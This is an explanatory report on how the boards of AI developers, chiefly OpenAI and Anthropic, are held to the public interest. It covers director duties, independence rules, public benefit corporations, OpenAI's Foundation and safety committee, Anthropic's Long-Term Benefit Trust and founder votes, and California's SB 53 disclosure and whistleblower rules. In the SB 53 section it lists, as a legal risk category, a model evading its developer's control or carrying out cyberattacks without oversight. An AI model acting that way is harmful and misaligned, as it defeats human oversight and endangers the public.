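# Making the boards of AI companies accountable to the public interest: mechanisms beyond independence, and the evidence that they work

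## What boards do, what independence means, and what else can hold them to account

A board of directors is the small group of people with legal authority over a company. At the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), the board's decisions, including whether to sell a new and possibly dangerous model, affect many people who own no shares and have no vote. Stock exchanges try to keep boards honest by requiring independent directors, who have no material tie to the company or its managers and so have one fewer reason to decide badly. But independence alone creates no duty towards the public, and it does not ensure that anyone sees the facts about a risky product.

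Some AI developers have therefore added other mechanisms, and lawmakers have imposed a few more: a nonprofit parent or a trust that picks directors, disclosure rules, protection for employees who object, and pay that depends on long-term results. The important question is whether each mechanism still works when following it will soon cost the company money.

### The job of a board

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their boards. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs the people who do. In practice, directors meet a handful of times a year and leave daily business to executives, but they keep the large decisions. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* includes among these setting long-term strategy and hiring and firing executives, including the chief executive. A board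 can also delegate most of its powers to a committee of its members. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

Directors must also make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. This is the closest thing in the state's guide to a duty to oversee risk, and it covers roughly the risks that regulation covers. It offers much less guidance to a director who learns that a model is hazardous but that no statute forbids its release.

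Shareholders elect the board of a typical American corporation, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually also dismiss a director without giving a reason. Young technology companies differ mainly in who the shareholders are. Venture capital firms usually invest in return for board seats and often end up with most of the votes, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). Fan and Nguyen cite a lawsuit over the start-up NetScaler, where one such firm had come to own 60 percent and the founder 3 percent.

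The Delaware Code contains an exception that is important for AI developers. If a company's charter, its founding document, gives one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. A trust can hold these shares without any claim on the company's profits.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone who looks after other people's property to put those people's interests ahead of their own. In Delaware they owe it to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty includes loyalty, which requires directors to act in good faith for the company and forbids them to use their seat for private gain or break the law to make a profit. It also includes care, which requires them to base decisions on good information and read critically what managers give them. Courts find a breach of care only where directors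 were grossly negligent, and a company's charter may free directors from having to pay damages for such a breach.

The business judgment rule also protects directors. If most of them have no personal stake in a decision, and they make it carefully and in good faith, a court will not second-guess it, even if it turns out badly. A board can rely on this rule whether it releases a hazardous AI model or holds it back because a disaster would ruin the company.

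### The exchange's test, and what it leaves out

A company that lists its shares takes on the exchange's rules as well. Under the NYSE's *Listed Company Manual*, the rulebook of the New York Stock Exchange, a majority of directors must be independent. The board itself has to determine that each of them has no material relationship with the company. Certain facts then disqualify a person whatever the board thinks:

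- employment by the company within the last three years;
- more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company in any twelve months of that period, not counting directors' fees;
- a current job at a firm whose dealings with the company exceeded $1 million or 2 percent of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three years;
- certain ties to the company's auditor, or to a firm whose pay committee includes one of the company's executives.

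Close relatives' ties count too, with some variations, but a large shareholding does not. The exchange's stated concern is independence from management, so someone whose wealth depends on the share price can still be an independent director. The exchange's test also matters in Delaware courts. When someone challenges a deal in which an insider has an interest, a listed company's director who passed the test and is not a party to the deal starts with a strong presumption of being disinterested.

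Independence tests cover only the ties a director must not have. They don't determine whom the director answers to, which is normally whoever holds the votes, or what the director gets to know. NYSE rules require someone with accounting expertise on the audit committee, which must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise accounting and auditing concerns. That channel doesn't have to cover an engineer's concerns about a model's behaviour. Independence also doesn't protect a director who objects, since a majority of the votes can usually end the appointment.

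The exchange exempts a company from the majority rule if one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for its directors. It calls such a company controlled. *Independence Day*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that Nasdaq has a similar exception. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, describes Anthropic as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. The Standard reported that this is because an outside trust has power over its board. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, who is the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. An arrangement meant to protect the board from shareholders therefore also exempted the company from a rule meant to limit managers' influence over the board.

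### The public benefit corporation

Since 1 August 2013, Delaware has offered a legal form for companies that want a duty beyond profit, the public benefit corporation (PBC) (H2O online law casebook, *Public Benefit Corporations*). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a PBC as a for-profit company whose charter names at least one specific public benefit. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Anthropic is a PBC whose named benefit is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". OpenAI's for-profit company is also a PBC.

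The duty is easy to meet because directors satisfy it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to meet the balancing duty has not acted in bad faith or breached the duty of loyalty, which largely removes the threat of personal liability.

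The reporting requirements are also light. At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress and assesses the results. The company must publish the statement or get outside certification only if its own charter or bylaws require it.

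Only stockholders can sue a PBC's directors for balancing badly. Directors owe the public no duty based on its interest in the company's public benefit, so a person harmed by the company's product cannot sue on that ground. The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. An ordinary Delaware corporation has no such minimum for stockholders who sue on the company's behalf, as H2O points out. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, the plaintiffs would need a combined stake of $10 billion. If Anthropic were listed at $1.5 trillion, the expected valuation given by The Standard, 2 percent would be $30 billion, so the $2 million minimum would apply. Many investment funds could meet that minimum, though they would have bought the shares to make money.

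The PBC form, then, mostly permits directors to consider the public's interest. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated its use with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, in his view refusing the offer would have breached their fiduciary duty, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. A PBC's directors could have weighed the public's interest against the price, though they would still have been free to sell.

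### Four levers beyond independence

If neither independence nor the PBC form makes a board defend the public interest, something else has to change what directors want, know or fear. There are four places to intervene.

One way to hold a board to account is through the power to appoint and remove its directors. A company can give this power to a mission guardian, a person or body that has power over the board or its decisions and is responsible for protecting the public purpose. At OpenAI, the guardian is the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director of the for-profit company, according to Fortune (2026).

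Disclosure, by contrast, works by changing who knows what, and its audience matters as much as its content. Before selling shares, Anthropic had to set out its risks for investors, and it devoted 93 of the document's 335 pages to them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Information also depends on people willing to bring bad news. Directors and employees who dissent, meaning they openly object to a company decision, can lose their jobs. Whistleblower protection forbids punishing someone who reports wrongdoing or danger. For example, a law might entitle an engineer to get her job back if the company fired her for taking a safety report to a regulator. A whistleblower reward pays someone whose report leads to a penalty or recovery.

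The remaining mechanism is pay, including what people are paid for and when they receive it. A company could hold back a third of its chief executive's bonus for five years and cancel it if a model released in the meantime did serious harm. Current guidance in the NYSE's rules emphasizes other factors. It recommends that the committee setting a chief executive's long-term pay consider the company's performance, its relative shareholder return and what comparable chief executives receive.

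### The costly conflict

A company can usually serve the public and protect its revenue at the same time. Fixing a bug that would embarrass the company at launch does both, so a board that insists on the fix shows little about whether it would put the public ahead of revenue. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". A costly conflict, in this sense, is a decision in which the public interest and near-term revenue favor different choices.

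In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company plans to release a model on Monday. A safety reviewer finds that it gives novices much better help breaking into hospital networks than the previous version did, and she thinks two months of work would fix this. The sales team expects the model to bring in $300 million a month, and a rival will launch in three weeks. The chief executive wants to go ahead.

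Even if all the directors are independent, the release might still go ahead on Monday. The reviewer's manager might not pass on her finding, so the board sees only a slide marked "mitigations in progress". If the finding does reach the board, the directors may still approve the release because they know that the investors who elected them want the $600 million. The reviewer may also have kept quiet after watching a colleague lose his job over a similar memo. The executives who decide what the board hears may receive bonuses based on this year's revenue. Fixing one of these problems does little if another remains. For example, a nonprofit with the power to replace the whole board cannot act on a report it never receives.

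Delay is not always right, because the reviewer may be wrong about the danger or the fix may take less than two months. A mechanism passes the test if the finding reaches people who have the power to wait and would do so if the evidence warranted it, even at a cost of $600 million.

### Why AI developers are a hard case

Anthropic told investors in its filing that advanced AI without enough safeguards could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, and that its models might advance faster than it could put safety measures in place. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported a further warning that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the company will probably spend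 its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars. This has little precedent, since the few listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

The pressure also comes from people other than shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their theory, each holder in a company with many small shareholders knows that a single vote won't decide a takeover, feels little responsibility for the result, and sells to a bidder who would raise profits by doing harm. Boards that want to keep control anticipate this and make the harmful, profitable choice first. The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The paper argues that others with a stake in future profits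 could still push in the same direction, chiefly the large technology companies that supply money and computing power and the scarce engineers who hold equity. In the invented case above, they could include the reviewer's own colleagues.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory predicts what directors would do under stated assumptions. It can show that a mechanism would fail even under those assumptions, for example because a reward is too small to make up for a lost career, but it cannot show how many real directors fit them. Laboratory experiments help by testing how real people behave. If a researcher randomly chooses which groups of volunteers are offered a payment for reporting cheating, any difference in reporting can be attributed to the payment. However, the volunteers usually risk only a few dollars and a few hours, far less than a director who could lose a career.

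Company data records decisions made with real careers and money at stake, but comparisons can mislead because companies choose their own boards. If firms in trouble tend to add independent directors, a simple comparison will make independence look harmful. Researchers can avoid this problem when a law forces a change on some companies and not on others. Even then, they can mostly measure only profit, share prices or fraud, and a firm can do well on all three measures while putting the public at risk.

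Case records come closest to showing how boards handle a costly conflict, since they can show what a particular board did with a particular sum at stake. But people can draw opposite conclusions from the same case. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days, as Fan and Nguyen recount. A paper covered by Fortune concludes that the directors hurt investors and damaged the mission they were supposed to protect. Someone else could conclude that the board had the right power but too few allies among the staff. This case is known only because the fight became public. If another board quietly held a model back for two months, or quietly let one through, outsiders have probably never heard of it.

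## Who appoints and removes directors at OpenAI and Anthropic

Boards leave little trace of their quiet decisions, but the rules about who can overrule them are written down, and for OpenAI and Anthropic those rules are largely public. Each company has a body responsible for protecting its mission, which appoints most or all of its directors. At OpenAI, a committee of that body can also stop the release of a model, and state officials can go to court to protect the arrangement. The body at Anthropic can only choose directors, and a large enough majority of votes can abolish it.

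### How OpenAI came to sign agreements with two states

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit later came to control a for-profit company, and in 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended that control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October. Under Delaware law her office represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed for changes, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation.

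In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the revised deal in return for commitments that this report calls the restructuring agreements. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed by OpenAI and the state, is the more detailed text and ends only if both sides consent in writing. Delaware's commitments overlap with it on nearly every point about control and safety.

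### What the OpenAI Foundation can do to directors

The Foundation controls the for-profit company through a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds them, its board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. The memorandum describes only the appointment power as "sole", so it is unclear whether other shareholders can also vote a director out. Even if they can, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

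The Foundation can also block the obvious ways around this power. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself, change the mission in its charter, amend its governance guidelines or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create shares with a vote in director elections, except for some Class B shares.

Overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors. The chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may not sit on the company's board, and within a year of the restructuring at least one other Foundation director had to stay off it. All the others may serve on both. A director on both boards who approved a dangerous release at the company would have to decide, at the Foundation, whether to remove herself for it. The memorandum addresses this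 conflict with annual training for these directors on their duties to each board, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps to provide.

The company's board must also have a majority of independent directors, and only independent directors may sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees. Stock exchanges would require less of a controlled company. These rules do not limit the overlap with the Foundation's board, because a seat there does not make someone an employee or manager of the company.

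### A duty to ignore money, and a committee that can say no

On most questions, the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company have the ordinary duty of PBC directors to balance profit against other interests. On safety and security, the charter must require them to consider only the mission, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", according to the California Attorney General's memorandum. In the invented case of the Monday release, the $600 million that a two-month delay would cost would no longer be a lawful reason to go ahead. The rule also helps protect a director who wants to wait, because a shareholder could hardly fault her for neglecting revenue she had no right to consider.

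The effect of the stricter duty depends on what counts as a safety issue, which the memorandum does not define. A two-month launch delay also affects sales, staffing and competition. If the chief executive presents it to the board as a question of launch timing, somebody has to object to that label before the stricter duty applies. Directors could also cite the mission as a reason to release a model. A director could sincerely believe that humanity would be worse off if a less careful rival took the market, and vote the same way she would have if her motive were profit. A court would struggle to tell which reason decided her vote.

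The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees and reviews how OpenAI and the companies it controls handle safety and security when they develop and deploy models. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The committee can require mitigations, up to halting a release, even when the model falls below the risk thresholds that would otherwise permit release. Thresholds cover only the dangers that their writers foresaw. The committee could therefore block a model that passed every listed test but turned out to help novices attack hospitals.

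It is less certain that the committee would hear about the problem. Its chair, who was the computer scientist Zico Kolter at the time of the restructuring, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives everything the board regularly receives, along with any additional material it gets on AI safety and security. But if a manager leaves the reviewer's finding out of the board papers, the chair doesn't get it either.

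The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A committee that suspected trouble could use this access to talk to engineers directly. But it would have to suspect something first, so the treatment of employees who object matters even where a guardian has strong legal powers.

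OpenAI's company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which improves on the PBC statute's requirement of a statement to stockholders every two years. But the memorandum does not require OpenAI to disclose how often the SSC delayed a model, or which releases it considered and allowed, so outsiders may not learn from the reports whether the committee has ever used its main power.

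### Who can hold the Foundation to its word

The California Attorney General must receive at least 21 days' written notice before the OpenAI Foundation consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material weakening of the Foundation's Class N rights, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of California. A notice that omits material facts doesn't count as filed, so the 21 days don't begin. The attorney general can hire outside experts to review a transaction, and the Foundation pays their reasonable costs. Changes to the Safety and Security Committee's authority also require advance notice, but with no fixed number of days. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the attorney general's staff twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available every quarter.

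Notice does not give an attorney general a veto. To stop a change, the attorney general would have to negotiate or sue, either in San Francisco's Superior Court, which hears disputes under the memorandum, or under the state's general authority over charities. Still, the arrangement gives someone with no claim on OpenAI's profits standing to act for the public, which the PBC statute does not.

However, California has an economic interest in OpenAI. The memorandum's opening pages mention the thousands of jobs OpenAI provides in the state, the more than a billion dollars a year it contributes to the state's economy, and its plans to expand there. OpenAI also committed to keeping its headquarters in California. An attorney general deciding whether to fight the company over safety would be dealing with a large employer and taxpayer, and so could face the same kind of costly conflict they are supposed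 to resolve.

The two sides can also change the agreement's terms. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune he would not be surprised if the company asked for changes should the agreement make it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. OpenAI would then be asking when the guardian's powers were costing its investors money and when the state might most fear losing the company's goodwill.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

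At Anthropic, a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. It holds this power through a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits and generally no vote on the matters that go to ordinary shareholders. The Trust is meant to have five trustees, whom Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

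The fullest account of the Trust's inner workings is *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design the Trust. They call it a purpose trust. Trustees of an ordinary trust manage it for particular people, but these trustees must pursue a stated purpose. That purpose mirrors the company's own, which is to combine profit with the mission and with the interests of the people Anthropic affects. A trustee could therefore give weight to revenue when considering a risky release, whereas OpenAI's directors may not do so on a safety question.

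Anthropic chose the initial trustees. The trustees now choose their successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Trustees serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues present as a form of accountability because the trustees must re-evaluate one another often. The short term also makes dissent riskier for a trustee, because her colleagues can decline to reappoint her instead of having to dismiss her.

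The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. The company may refuse in certain cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a burden clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The Trust must also receive advance notice of some important actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who read the company's certificate of incorporation. Notice gives the trustees time to raise the matter with the directors they appointed, but no right to block the action themselves.

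The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot dismiss the company's chief executive. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (2023), an Anthropic spokesperson said the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even once it had all its board seats. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reached the same conclusion from the 2026 prospectus. The Trust would have to work through the board. If its appointees were unwilling to dismiss the chief executive, the trustees could replace them with directors who might do so. That process is slow, and the new directors would still have to balance the mission against profit.

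### Four seats out of seven, perhaps with a condition

The Trust's share of the board grew by design. Morley and colleagues described a plan in which the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The board has since grown to seven seats. Press reports differ on whether the Trust fills four of them on its own or needs a committee's consent to fill the seventh.

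The certificate in force in early October 2026 supports the simpler version. As loops read it, the Trust elected four directors, common shareholders two and holders of voting preferred shares one, and the post mentions no committee whose consent the Trust would need. The prospectus gives the Trust a majority of the authorized seats but says it "generally" has the authority to elect and remove those directors, which leaves room for an exception. One could be in a voting agreement that the Trust appears to have joined. The agreement wasn't public when loops wrote, but loops suggested it might bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The evidence therefore better supports four seats, though one of them could be subject to a condition.

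That condition would prevent the Trust from assembling a majority against the wishes of the person whose approval it needed for the fourth seat, because it would control only three seats on its own. An empty seat has a similar effect. When loops wrote, one of the Trust's four seats was vacant because Jay Kreps had resigned in May. The remaining six directors could split evenly, and the certificate let the chief executive break a tie, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. A vacancy could thus give the deciding vote on a disputed release to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, instead of the Trust's appointees.

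According to loops, both members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee in October 2026, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell, held seats that the Trust fills, although loops inferred this for Liddell by elimination. As company directors, they must still balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit. OpenAI deliberately put its safety committee outside the company and kept the committee's chair off the company's board.

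### The founders' half of the votes

Under the prospectus, Anthropic issues one Class F share just before the public offering to Founder LLC, a company whose members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and five other co-founders. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. It has no claim on profits, and its voting power doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares the founders keep.

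Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). A majority decides how to cast the LLC's entire 50.1 percent of the vote, so any four of the seven founders can elect the remaining directors (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Holders of Class A shares will have the other 49.9 percent. They include investors who buy in the offering and the founders, who each own more than 200 million of these shares. Anthropic warns buyers that they cannot change the outcome of a director election "regardless of how they vote".

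Public investors can buy only one of Anthropic's five classes of common stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Class N shares go mainly to strategic business partners and generally carry no vote, which at least keeps those partners from voting for directors. Class E shares go to employees other than the co-founders and carry a vote on limited matters.

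Anthropic justifies the founders' vote by arguing that they are unusually well placed to look after its mission. They can refuse investors who want a model released quickly. According to The Straits Times, they have also pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, which weakens their personal reason to chase the share price, though the remaining 20 percent is still worth a fortune. But two of the seven founders are the chief executive and the president, so the vote that protects the company from impatient shareholders also protects its managers from shareholders who think they are running it badly or recklessly. The Trust's majority on the board is the main check on those managers, and the founders will have been consulting its trustees about who should join the Trust.

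Founder control is meant to be temporary. Once most of the co-founders have gone and the Class F share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years, according to The Standard. A staggered board slows down a hostile buyer, who can contest only about a third of the seats in any one year. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can also remove the members of a staggered board only for cause. Both features would give directors more security in a costly conflict, whether they are cautious or reckless. According to the filing, the Class T share could pass to someone with no commitment to the mission, but the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

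### The fail-safe

The Trust's founding documents also allow it to be changed without the trustees' agreement. Morley and colleagues describe three routes. Trustees and stockholders can agree on an amendment. Trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders can also act alone, and the majority required grows over time. The lawyers call this last route a fail-safe that protects stockholders against the trustees, while critics call it a kill switch.

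AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected early on that Anthropic had not published the Trust's terms or shown that the Trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. Press reports put the threshold for a shareholder override at 85 percent of votes. Morley and colleagues gave no number, and loops found no clause in the 2026 certificate that would let shareholders override the Trust. The certificate allows Class T shares to be converted into ordinary ones only with the Trust's consent. Loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. The 85 percent figure therefore rests on press reports, and how the votes are counted matters as much as the number.

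If the threshold is 85 percent of all general votes, including the founders' special share, nobody could reach it without Founder LLC, which would hold 50.1 percent. The founders would need another 34.9 of the remaining 49.9 points, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes, and their own Class A shares would supply part of that. If the count excludes the founders' special share, large investors would have much more say.

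Employees may matter more than either calculation suggests. From a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. If that is right, the managers and staff whose work the Trust is supposed to check could end it, and outside investors are no longer the main threat. Many of these employees hold equity, and a long delay to an important model would cost them money. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, so employees could plausibly side with a popular founder against an oversight body.

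The fail-safe can affect decisions even if nobody ever uses it. In a small dispute the trustees are fairly safe, since it would be difficult to assemble such a large majority over one unwelcome director. But in a costly conflict the founders, employees and investors might all lose money at once for the same reason, which would make that majority easier to assemble. The trustees would know this when deciding how hard to push.

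### The two designs compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The Trust elects a majority; Founder LLC's 50.1 percent decides the other elections |
| Who can remove a director | The Foundation; the memorandum does not rule out a role for other shareholders | The Trust can generally remove its own appointees; Founder LLC has the deciding vote on general shareholder matters |
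| Who can remove the guardian | The Foundation's own board can give up its Class N shares | A very large majority of votes, reportedly 85 percent, can end the Trust's powers without its consent |
| Who can enforce the rules | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | The company, and groups of stockholders with a large enough stake held for long enough |
| Who can stop a release | The SSC, besides the company's own managers and board | The company's managers and board; the Trust can only replace directors |
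| What directors may weigh on safety | Only the mission | Profit, the people affected and the public benefit |

On paper, OpenAI's guardian is much better equipped to stop the Monday release. If the reviewer's finding reaches the SSC on Friday, the committee can order a halt over the weekend without replacing any directors. Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade directors they had appointed, or find new ones, while the model went out. But Anthropic's guardian is more separate from the company, since it is a distinct body with no financial stake, whereas most of OpenAI's Foundation directors may also be directors of the company they oversee.

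If OpenAI's Foundation stopped using its powers, an attorney general could at least ask why, and has regular meetings at which to do so. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's Trust agreement lets the company and certain long-term stockholders enforce the Trust. Both have much more reason to complain if the trustees are too strict than if they are too lenient. Neither represents the people who would be harmed by a premature release.

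### Companies that a founder controls

Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable guardian. Mark Zuckerberg holds super-voting shares in Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose recent stock market listing concentrated power in Musk, according to The Straits Times. An independent director at any of these companies can object to a release, but the person whose decision she opposes may have enough votes to replace her.

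Meta's history also suggests that a company does not always serve the public better when it can ignore its shareholders. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise child safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue. Some shareholders were on the public's side, but they could not win a vote that Zuckerberg opposed. The same risk exists at Anthropic, although at least four founders have to agree there.

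A law could cover companies that have not set up their own safety oversight. Fan and Nguyen propose making an AI safety committee on the board mandatory. The nearest model is the audit committee that stock exchanges already require. An AI safety committee would at least give every company, Meta as much as Anthropic, a fixed body to receive the reviewer's findings. Its power to act on them would depend on whether it could halt a release by itself and whether its members could consider the lost revenue, two questions that OpenAI and Anthropic have settled in opposite ways. It would depend even more on who picks the members. At a company where one person elects the whole board, that person would also decide who stays on the safety committee. Audit committees have the same weakness, but an outside auditor checks the accounts and a securities regulator can punish false ones. A safety committee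 under a founder's control would need similar backing from outside the company.

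## Rules on disclosure and on protecting employees who object

A committee with the power to halt a model still has to find out that something is wrong with it. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In a passage quoted in a California Assembly analysis of an earlier AI bill, they wrote that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and doubted that special corporate structures would change those incentives. They asked the companies to commit to more openness. California has since required some of that openness by law, and OpenAI has added a disclosure policy and outside assessors.

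### What SB 53 makes developers disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

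| What a large developer must provide | Who gets it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risk | The public | Within 30 days of any material change, with a justification |
| A report on each new model, with summaries of its risk assessments | The public | By the time of release |
| Summaries of the risks from using its models internally | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
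| A report of a critical safety incident | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Notice of an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
| Employees' anonymous warnings, with the company's responses | Its officers and directors | At least once a quarter |

The public learns least about the most alarming items, because incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the emergency office must produce a yearly report on incidents, but only with anonymized, aggregated information, so a reader might learn that there were four incidents but not which companies had them. The office also lacks clear powers to make a company change anything, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group.

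The framework has more force, because a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law. A board that approves a cautious framework therefore gives up a little freedom in a later dispute, but not much, since the company can rewrite the document. As the law is written, a company could loosen its framework on a Friday, release the model the following Monday and publish its justification four weeks later.

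One draft of the law would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to another California Assembly analysis. The enacted law only requires a company to describe its approach to using outside evaluators and to report how involved they were with each model.

### Who may report what

SB 53 gives its fullest protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide which. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, but only if they report something they reasonably believe is illegal.

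Contractors have neither protection. A California Assembly analysis from September 2025 lists their removal among the late changes to the bill, which Anthropic supported. AI companies often hire contractors to run safety evaluations or to attack a model to find weaknesses, so the change left out some of the people most likely to find a danger. New York's general whistleblower law does cover contractors. The European Union's whistleblower directive also covers family members, which would matter around San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

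A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53's disclosure rules, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The second phrase has a narrow definition. The risk must be a foreseeable one that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, because a model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
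- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The reviewer in the invented case of the Monday release probably counts as a covered employee. Her finding probably does not count as a catastrophic risk, because a novice who directs the model's attack on a hospital is a human overseeing it. The Institute for Law & AI also reads the law as excluding attacks that a person instructs the model to carry out, however much damage they do. SB 53 would protect the reviewer if the release also broke the company's published framework, so her case would have to rest on the wording of that document. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may halt a model that passes every risk threshold, but the employee who would have to tell the committee about such a model has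 the weakest protection.

To be protected, she also has to report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators, and it doesn't name mission guardians such as the SSC. The officials on it may not be able to do much, because California's attorney general has no clear mandate to step in where no law has been broken, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risk.

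### How a warning reaches the directors

A large developer must also run an internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. To use it, an employee need only believe in good faith that the company's activities pose such a danger or break the disclosure rules. The company must update her every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

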